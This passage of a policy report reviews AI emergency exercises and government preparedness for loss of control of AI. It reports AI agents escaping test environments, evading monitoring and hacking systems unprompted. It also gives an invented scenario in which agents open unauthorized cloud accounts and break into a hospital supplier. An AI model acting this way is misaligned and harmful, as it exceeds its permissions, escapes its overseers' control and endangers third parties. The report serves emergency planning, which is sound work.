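The table also groups RAND analysts with those from universities and other think tanks. If most of the 33 worked at RAND, the results partly reflect what RAND's staff thought of a RAND scenario.

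There is still a good case for mixed groups. Smith and colleagues expect real policy to come from a similar mix of AI experts and people with little technical knowledge. An analyst may notice that a plan requires engineers to do something impossible, and an official may know that the department in charge has no legal power to carry it out. But a junior analyst might hesitate to contradict a former deputy secretary. And if the lone official in run 3 was wrong about what the government could do, the analysts may not have known enough to object.

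RAND could keep the mixed groups and have its notetakers record whether an official or an analyst made each suggestion. It would have to combine the results of several runs before publishing them, because run 3 had only one official, who would otherwise be identifiable.

### What can an outsider check?

Severance and colleagues list all 14 players and both co-chairs of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's Munich exercise with their affiliations, so readers can look for connections. Gerald Epstein worked at RAND. Jane Halton chaired CEPI, which had helped run an exercise in Munich the year before. Joan Rohlfing was a former president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In a field this small, three organisations that reach the same conclusion may have consulted some of the same people.

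Smith and colleagues don't name their players, and neither does RAND's summary of the Viral Uplift exercises by Shenk and colleagues. Other organisers limit what people may repeat. The Ottawa workshop used the Chatham House Rule, and CSIS sent reporters out before members of Congress began to play.

Players have good reasons to want privacy. An official who publicly admits that her department couldn't trace an attack would give an enemy useful information and might attract press coverage. Without privacy, she might say that everything was under control, and the exercise would miss the problem.

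The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders have to trust the organisers' account. For Robot Insurgency, they can check who gave money, how many players of each type took part, what happened in each turn and, for many findings, how many groups raised the point, but they can't check what any player said or how strongly others disagreed. They also can't tell whether a different analyst would have identified the same seven key issues from the same notes. RAND could test this without naming anyone by asking two outside researchers to read the notes in confidence and write their own lists.

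Another gap is that RAND hasn't written up many of its runs. If RAND tends to publish the scenarios that produced clear lessons, the public record will make players look more decisive than they usually are.

Classified information can distort the results of even a published exercise. If the Pentagon already had a secret method for tracing AI agents, a player who knew about it would have to keep quiet while the others asked for one, and the notetaker would record a missing capability. Some of the gaps that players identify may therefore already have been filled in secret.

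Governments may also have rehearsed AI crises in secret. One precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which government hackers attacked the Pentagon's own networks. A secret rehearsal could use real plans and weaknesses, making it more realistic than a public one. But a power company or hospital wouldn't learn from it unless somebody passed on the lessons.

### The companies rehearse the aftermath

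AI companies that run exercises are both the sponsor and the possible cause of the crisis. Curi reported on 9 October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a large cyberattack. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

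RAND's players had to work out how to end a crisis, whereas the executives, by Curi's account, were concerned mainly with Congress. They knew AI regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that would follow a first disaster and were hurrying to educate lawmakers. They assumed Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down. They expected a shutdown to be difficult because the economy relies heavily on building AI infrastructure and anyone can download open-weight models.

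Large companies normally plan for an angry Congress, and lawmakers do need technical advice. But a legislature in a hurry tends to use whatever draft is available, and these companies would have had months to prepare one that suited them. Practising how to stop a runaway model and practising what to say afterwards could both count as "preparedness", and the companies haven't published enough to show how much time they spend on each.

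Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. People can at least check this prediction. If no such event has happened by October 2027, the insiders should become less confident.

### Is a frightening scenario evidence?

Lawson responded to the Axios story five days later. He traces the name of RAND's "Day After" exercises to a 1983 television film, watched by 100 million Americans, about the aftermath of a nuclear war. In one of RAND's cyber scenarios from the 1990s, Iran launched devastating attacks on the United States and its own neighbours. The United States has since fought a war with Iran, and Lawson writes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

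Lawson's main complaint is that the reasoning is circular. Experts write an alarming scenario, journalists report that serious people are alarmed, and readers take the alarm as evidence of the threat. No one needs to observe an attack for this to happen. He also compares companies' exercises to marketing aimed at Congress. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* gives him some support, because it describes RAND's 1990s cyber exercise as part of an effort to build a "sustainable national consensus" on strategy. An exercise with that aim is meant to persuade people as well as to learn from them.

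False alarms can also draw attention away from other dangers. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026), Lawson argues that similar stories about technological doom helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s.

Lawson accepts that contingency planning is important and that some political scientists are making wargames more systematic. The best reply to him is that a rehearsal can expose a gap without showing that its scenario is likely. Players in Robot Insurgency weren't sure which machines the government could switch off, and that gap exists whether the chance of an attack is 1 percent or 50 percent. Girven calls RAND's sessions a "growing empirical base", which is fair if it means evidence about how people reason, not about what AI will do.

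Evidence about AI has to come from outside the games, and some now exists. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) points out that experts had warned for years that models would one day carry out sophisticated, multi-step attacks. OpenAI's agents then did so. This breaks Lawson's circle for the claim that AI agents can hack a company without being told to, but not for the claim that they will soon cut off a country's power or water.

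His criticism matters most when preparation is expensive. A written plan is cheap enough to be worth having even if the crisis is unlikely. But a standing team of AI investigators that costs $200 million and would save $1 billion in a crisis is worth having only if the chance of that crisis is above 20 percent. A government couldn't find out whether it is by running the scenario more times.

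## How could AI exercises become part of national emergency planning?

AI exercises would become part of national emergency planning if governments used them to test written plans, made someone responsible for fixing what failed, and then tested the plans again. Few exercises since 2024 have completed these steps. By early December 2026, Britain had funded more AI testing and cyberdefence and was working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In the United States, a White House task force had commissioned a report on AI risks. There was no public sign that either government had rehearsed its own plan for an AI system that nobody controls.

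### The planning cycle

People who plan for floods, pandemics and cyberattacks broadly follow the same steps:

1. Write a plan.
2. Rehearse it.
3. Record what went wrong.
4. Give each repair to a named person, with a deadline and enough money.
5. Rehearse again to see whether the repairs worked.

Suppose a government plan gives officials one hour to reach an AI developer whose model is misbehaving. During an exercise, the official who calls finds that the number belongs to the developer's press office, which closes at 6 p.m. The organisers record the problem and give a colleague a month to get a number that someone answers at night. A different official tests the new number at the next exercise.

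Assigning responsibility for fixing the weaknesses an exercise reveals is the easiest step to skip, because fixes cost money and nobody sees the benefit until the next emergency. In October 2016, Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found that its plans would not cope with a severe one. Much of the work to fix them was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived a little over three years later. The public inquiry into Covid-19 found that some of this work had stalled while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

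The value of exercises depends on how many of the weaknesses they reveal are fixed. Suppose a plan has 40 weaknesses, and each exercise reveals half of those that remain. If officials fix 80 percent of the weaknesses revealed, 24 remain after one exercise and about 14 after two. If they fix only 10 percent, about 33 remain even after four exercises. A government that fixes so few would gain far more from making someone responsible for fixing them than from holding more exercises.

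Different AI exercises have missed different steps of the planning cycle. RAND's AGI games mostly start without a plan because none exists. The players ask for playbooks and RAND publishes their requests, but it can't order a department to write the playbooks. Repeating the scenario with new players gives better evidence about what officials want, but each group faces the same gaps.

CISA got further by testing a draft of its playbook before publishing it, but there is no public sign of a second round of testing. The US Army plans to try some of the tools it discussed with technology executives at its session. Singapore has an advantage over both because its exercise for defenders of critical infrastructure is annual, so organisers can find out in 2027 whether fixes made after the 2026 exercise worked.

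### What planners have proposed

Most proposals for AI emergencies concern what the plan should include. An early one, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024), covers loss of control, a foreign power stealing a powerful model, and people getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

Their three scenarios would also make a good set of exercises, because each tests a different part of the government. Counter-intelligence officers would probably lead after a theft, and health officials would have to deal with an outbreak. It is much less obvious who would lead after a loss of control, so officials would probably be most confused when rehearsing that scenario.

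RAND's July 2025 report on loss-of-control emergencies, by Somani and colleagues, organises the problem around detection, escalation and containment. Someone has to notice that a system is behaving dangerously, tell the people who can act, and stop the system or limit what it can reach. Tabletop exercises are suited to practising escalation, but detection needs technical tests. Containment needs both, because an engineer must be able to cut off the model and someone must have the authority to order it.

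In November 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *The Loss of Control Playbook*. It distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. It also recommends paying attention to where people deploy an AI system, what tools it can use and what permissions it has. Organisations can restrict all of these today, without first working out how to make AI reliably follow its developers' intentions.

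That advice would be easy to turn into an exercise. An electricity company could list every system its AI agents are allowed to access, and the organisers could then announce that one agent had stopped obeying instructions. If the engineers needed two days to find out what that agent could reach, the list was wrong or out of date.

The Institute for Security and Technology's scale of warning levels, published in February 2026, gives companies and governments a common language for deciding when to worry. An official learns much more from "We think this is Level 2" than from "one of our agents did something odd". But the number helps only if both sides have agreed what each of them does at Level 2, and would assign the same event to the same level. Organisers could easily test whether their ratings match by giving ten short descriptions of incidents to company engineers and government officials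 separately and comparing their answers.

In a July 2026 RAND publication, Jackson argued for resilience. Resilience is usually a no-regret measure, since a hospital that can admit patients on paper will keep working no matter what disabled its computers. It also gives investigators more time to look for the cause, because the government is under less pressure to restore services. An exercise can test resilience directly by switching off a real but unimportant system for an afternoon.

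Resilience and containment compete for money, though, and neither can replace the other. Paper backups in every hospital would help those that lose their records, but they would not stop an agent that is copying itself between data centres. A government that expects to detect problems early should spend relatively more on containment, but after the incidents of July 2026 it would be rash to rely on early detection.

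### A warning on a Friday evening

An invented example shows how these ideas would work together. An AI company is testing a new model on a Friday evening.

| Time | What people know | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | An agent has opened an account with an outside cloud company, which its task doesn't require | The on-call engineer pauses that agent |
| 18:40 | Six more agents have tried the same thing, and two have succeeded | The engineer pauses the whole test and calls the head of security |
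| 19:30 | A program that the agents left at the cloud company is still running and has broken into a hospital supplier | The head of security calls the cloud company and the government |
| 20:15 | The cloud company has stopped the program but can't rule out copies elsewhere | Officials warn hospitals and ask other cloud companies to search |
| Monday | Nobody has found another copy | The company hands over its records, and officials start listing what went wrong |

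In RAND's terms, the 18:00 alert is detection, the phone calls are escalation, and pausing the agents and stopping the program are containment. Containment starts before escalation here, which is sensible because an engineer shouldn't need a minister's permission to pause one agent. By 19:30 the incident would probably be at Level 2 on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, like the July incidents.

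The company probably called the government too late. A step is worth taking when

chance that the danger is real × harm the step would prevent > cost of the step.

Suppose each step would prevent 100 units of harm if the danger were real. Calling the government does 2 units of harm by taking up everybody's time, pausing the test does 5, and disconnecting all of the cloud company's customers does 40. The call is worthwhile once the chance of real danger passes 2 percent, the pause at 5 percent and the disconnection at 40 percent. At 18:00 the engineer might reasonably have put the chance at 1 percent, since agents often do strange but harmless things. By 18:40 it might have been 10 percent. That justified both pausing the test and calling the government, but the company didn't call for another 50 minutes.

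The company delays because, like the bank deciding whether to report an attack to CISA, it has its own losses to consider. If it puts those losses at 15 units, it will wait until the chance passes 15 percent, even if it cares about the harm as much as everyone else does. An agreed rule, such as calling whenever several agents have tried to reach an outside system without permission, would take this decision away from a tired manager who has a reason to hope for the best.

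A rehearsal could make the evening's events harder to handle. The government's emergency number might go unanswered, or the cloud company might refuse to stop a customer's program without a court order. In another version, the incident might be a false alarm because the engineer who set the task had allowed the use of outside accounts and forgotten to record it. Officials who have practised only with real emergencies won't know how to call off the response to a false alarm.

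### What governments had adopted by December 2026

Governments had done more to prevent, detect and report AI incidents than to rehearse responding to them. In the table, a measure counts as rehearsed only if people have publicly practised using it.

| Measure | Where | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Federal standards and independent test sites for advanced AI | United States | Proposed by two senators |
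| Reporting of near misses | Britain | Under consideration |
| Reporting of serious cyberattacks within 24 hours | Britain | In a bill that has not yet passed |
| Ways to respond to incidents involving AI agents | Britain | Announced, with work under way |
| Report on AI risks for the White House task force | United States | Commissioned |
| AI testing and stronger cyberdefences | Britain | Funded |
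| Reporting of serious incidents by AI developers | European Union | Law |
| AI security in the national emergency plan | China | Adopted |
| Playbook for attacks on AI systems | United States | Rehearsed in 2024 and published in 2025 |

### Britain

In February 2026, British ministers answered questions about loss of control of AI mostly by pointing to risk registers and research. The Cabinet Office went further on 12 October in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which says the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are now looking at how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office expects that a major incident could move faster and spread further than the emergencies governments usually face, and that handling it would take new expertise.

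The government is also considering how organisations should identify and report near misses, and whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss of control. None of the four headline measures in the October announcement is an exercise. It may be too early for a full exercise, since officials can't test a plan they haven't written. But a two-hour discussion of a half-finished plan would be an easy way to find its worst mistakes.

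One part of the October programme already has a good way of tracking repairs. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, as saying that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. The government could use the same measure for exercises by publishing how many problems an exercise found and how long officials took to fix them, without revealing what the problems were.

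Narayan also said that the AI Security Institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had previously stopped testers outside the United States from accessing such models. A British plan should therefore work even if the institute can't examine the model causing the trouble. An exercise could test this by telling the players halfway through that Washington has withdrawn access.

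Reporting rules may not give the government much warning either. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the government defined an incident. She added that companies would also have to monitor their agents, because people often discover breaches by agents months later. Her company sells security products and would benefit from such a requirement, but her point is sound, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, however short the deadline.

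The subject became more urgent in late November, when a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was continuing. On 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent him a four-page letter about the growing risks. The letter became public the next day.

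The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute believes AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remains "highly uncertain". The institute thinks current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and sees no reliable evidence that they will be good enough for much more capable systems. It also says the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

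This is expert judgement rather than a measurement, and the institute is open about its uncertainty. But the judgement strengthens the case for emergency plans in particular. The institute isn't confident in today's safety techniques, so besides getting companies to use them, the government needs to know what it would do if they failed.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out several measures that Burnham announced on 30 November. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyberdefences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Experts will look for lessons in the attack on the pensions department, and the government will quickly review the cyberdefences of every department. Burnham also promised to pass the Cyber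 Security and Resilience Bill, which would cover data centres and IT suppliers and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours.

These reviews could become the middle of a planning cycle. The attack on the pensions department tested it harder than an exercise would, and the review should show what failed. The government would then have to assign each repair to someone and test it, ideally in a different department, since the next attack may well be elsewhere. A committee chaired by the prime minister is well placed to insist on this, but less able to run a response at short notice outside working hours, so the plan still has to name the official who can act before the committee meets.

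The Straits Times reports that the National Cyber Security Centre wants Britain to be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. An annual exercise would allow only about two rehearsals in that period, the first to find gaps and the second to check whether those gaps have been closed. The National Cyber Action Plan, which the government will publish on 9 December, would be an obvious place to set the dates.

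In *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026), the journalist Shehab Khan complains that "principles are not laws" and that the government hasn't committed to new AI legislation. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, also thinks the government has more to do, as the title of its *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026) shows. Unlike principles, a law could oblige companies to report incidents and take part in exercises, but ministers can rehearse their own response without one.

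AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of discovering it, partly because the agents were running in its own systems. A plan that depends on the same speed would fail if the agents belonged to a company in another country.

### The United States

President Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October 2026, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It will also coordinate the federal government's dealings with these groups, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).

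The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for its work, Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends in mid-February 2027. At the meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the President's science and technology advisers on three kinds of risk: threats to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other misuse, and the control of AI models.

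RAND and others have already run exercises on very similar subjects to these, so the advisers could start from existing lists of missing capabilities and playbooks. They could also hold a short exercise before they finish. For example, if they recommend that one agency take charge when a company loses control of a model, they could spend an afternoon testing whether that agency knows whom to call and has the legal power to act.

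CISA would be the natural agency to help, because it has already run AI exercises with companies and works with the operators of power stations, ports and hospitals. But it has been missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. An intelligence chief's knowledge of foreign hackers wouldn't be enough to help a water company switch to manual pumps, which requires an agency that knows how water companies work.

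CISA has a part in other AI work. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, required CISA's director to help find out whether federal grants could support AI tools that detect software flaws. It also gave CISA a role, alongside the Treasury and the National Security Agency, in work on deploying frontier models securely. The agency's absence from discussion of the task force therefore doesn't mean that the administration has excluded it from AI security altogether, but it leaves open who would bring the operators into an exercise.

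Axios reported in June that the intelligence and defence agencies had until October to create their own partnership with frontier AI companies, for sharing information about threats and attacking AI systems together to find their weaknesses. Axios' *AI+ Government* also lists helping to secure advanced AI systems among the partnership's purposes. Joint attacks test the technology, and with a little more effort the same people could also rehearse the response, by having the company's staff call the government about a weakness the team had just found.

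On 13 October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and the White House science office. They asked for stronger federal standards, independent testing of AI models and more use of AI for defence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They noted that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or behaved unexpectedly in other ways.

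The senators want the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to test models for dangerous abilities, including escaping from a test environment. Federal testing of frontier models is currently voluntary. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that the administration has a testing agreement with several AI companies but has not published it. Johnson also reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress that METR had, at OpenAI's invitation, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and that confidentiality agreements restrict what its researchers can say about parts of their work.

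An emergency plan is weak if it depends on a company inviting investigators in. During a crisis, the company might decide that it has no time for outsiders, or its lawyers might object. A government could settle in advance which investigators may enter, what records they may see and how quickly. It could then test the agreement by sending them in unannounced during an exercise, and revise it if they still had no passwords the next morning.

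Better testing wouldn't remove the need for rehearsals. A test that shows a model can break out of its environment doesn't show whether a duty officer at the Department of Homeland Security would know what to do about it. The bill that two members of Congress introduced in July would let the department's secretary order a model shut down, but someone would still have to identify the right model, reach the people running it, check that they had obeyed, and deal with the businesses that relied on it. If the bill becomes law, an early exercise should start with the secretary giving that order.

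Congress could pass a short law requiring the government to rehearse an AI emergency every year, assign each problem the exercise reveals to a named agency, and tell Congress how many remain unsolved. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), testimony to two House subcommittees, Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology called for congressional leadership to strengthen American institutions, using three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage as examples.

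### The European Union and China

The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States in requiring AI companies to report incidents. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Such incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

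Under this definition, the company in the Friday example might have nothing to report. The agents broke into a hospital supplier, but nobody was hurt and the hospitals kept working. The definition works better for recording harm than for giving early warning of it, so Britain's interest in near misses is worthwhile. Even after a perfect report, someone in Brussels or a national capital would still have to decide how to respond, and incidents that cross borders would need several governments to decide together. The officials in the FlowGPT exercises wanted agreed thresholds for these decisions.

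China revised its national emergency plan in February 2025 and included AI security among the risks it covers. That gives Chinese officials a reason to write more detailed plans and to ask for money to rehearse them. But a city official still wouldn't know from a mention in a national plan whether to disconnect a data centre. If Chinese agencies have held exercises on AI emergencies, even a brief account would be very useful to foreign governments, because they would then know which ministry to call.

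### Is a separate AI plan worth having?

A government that already has too many emergency plans could object that an AI plan would mostly repeat them. Britain and the United States have plans for cyberattacks, and general plans for tasks common to most disasters, such as warning the public and keeping hospitals open. Another plan could even do harm. If a hospital's computers fail, the staff shouldn't have to decide whether it is a cyber emergency or an AI emergency before they know whom to call.

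This is a good argument against a separate plan, but it leaves room for a short AI supplement to the existing ones. The supplement would cover only what is new: who can have a model paused, how to search cloud companies for copies of an agent, and which AI tools defenders may use. Existing cyber plans may not be enough. CISA's playbook, for example, has no procedure for an AI system that misbehaves without an attacker. A government could find out what its own plans lack by revealing, halfway through a cyber exercise it had already scheduled, that nobody is directing the attack. If the players cope well, the government doesn't need the supplement.

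The cost of an exercise is a weaker objection than the cost of fixing the problems it reveals. A two-hour session with 13 officials takes 26 hours of their time, plus the organisers' preparation. But if it revealed that 50 hospitals couldn't admit patients without their computers, and a backup cost £200,000 for each, the government would face a bill of £10 million, and ministers might wish they hadn't found out. The hospitals would be just as vulnerable without the exercise, though, and ministers could still decide that the money would do more good elsewhere. Setting aside a repair budget before the exercise would make the results harder to ignore and force the organisers to rank the problems instead of asking for money to fix them all.

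The hardest objection to answer is that governments may prepare for the wrong crisis. The Covid inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its planning concentrated on influenza. AI changes faster than viruses, so a plan written around the AI agents of 2026 could be out of date within two years. Rehearsing an outdated plan could make the response worse if officials waste the first day of a crisis looking for the emergency they had practised.

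One step is to write plans around tasks instead of specific scenarios. In almost any AI emergency, officials will need to find out what is happening, reach the right companies, isolate machines, restore services and tell the public the truth. Exercise organisers can then change the cause each time, using a runaway agent one year, a hostile state the next, and sometimes a simple software fault that has nothing to do with AI. Because players won't know the cause in advance, they will have to look at the evidence.

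Some preparations only work against one kind of crisis. For example, an agreement that lets the government ask a developer to pause its model would not help against agents running on an open-weight model. A government should therefore be more willing to pay for backups and emergency contacts, which help in many crises, than for an expensive defence against one. It should buy more specific defences when evidence from outside the exercises shows that it will need them, such as a model demonstrating the relevant ability in a test, or a series of similar near misses at several companies.
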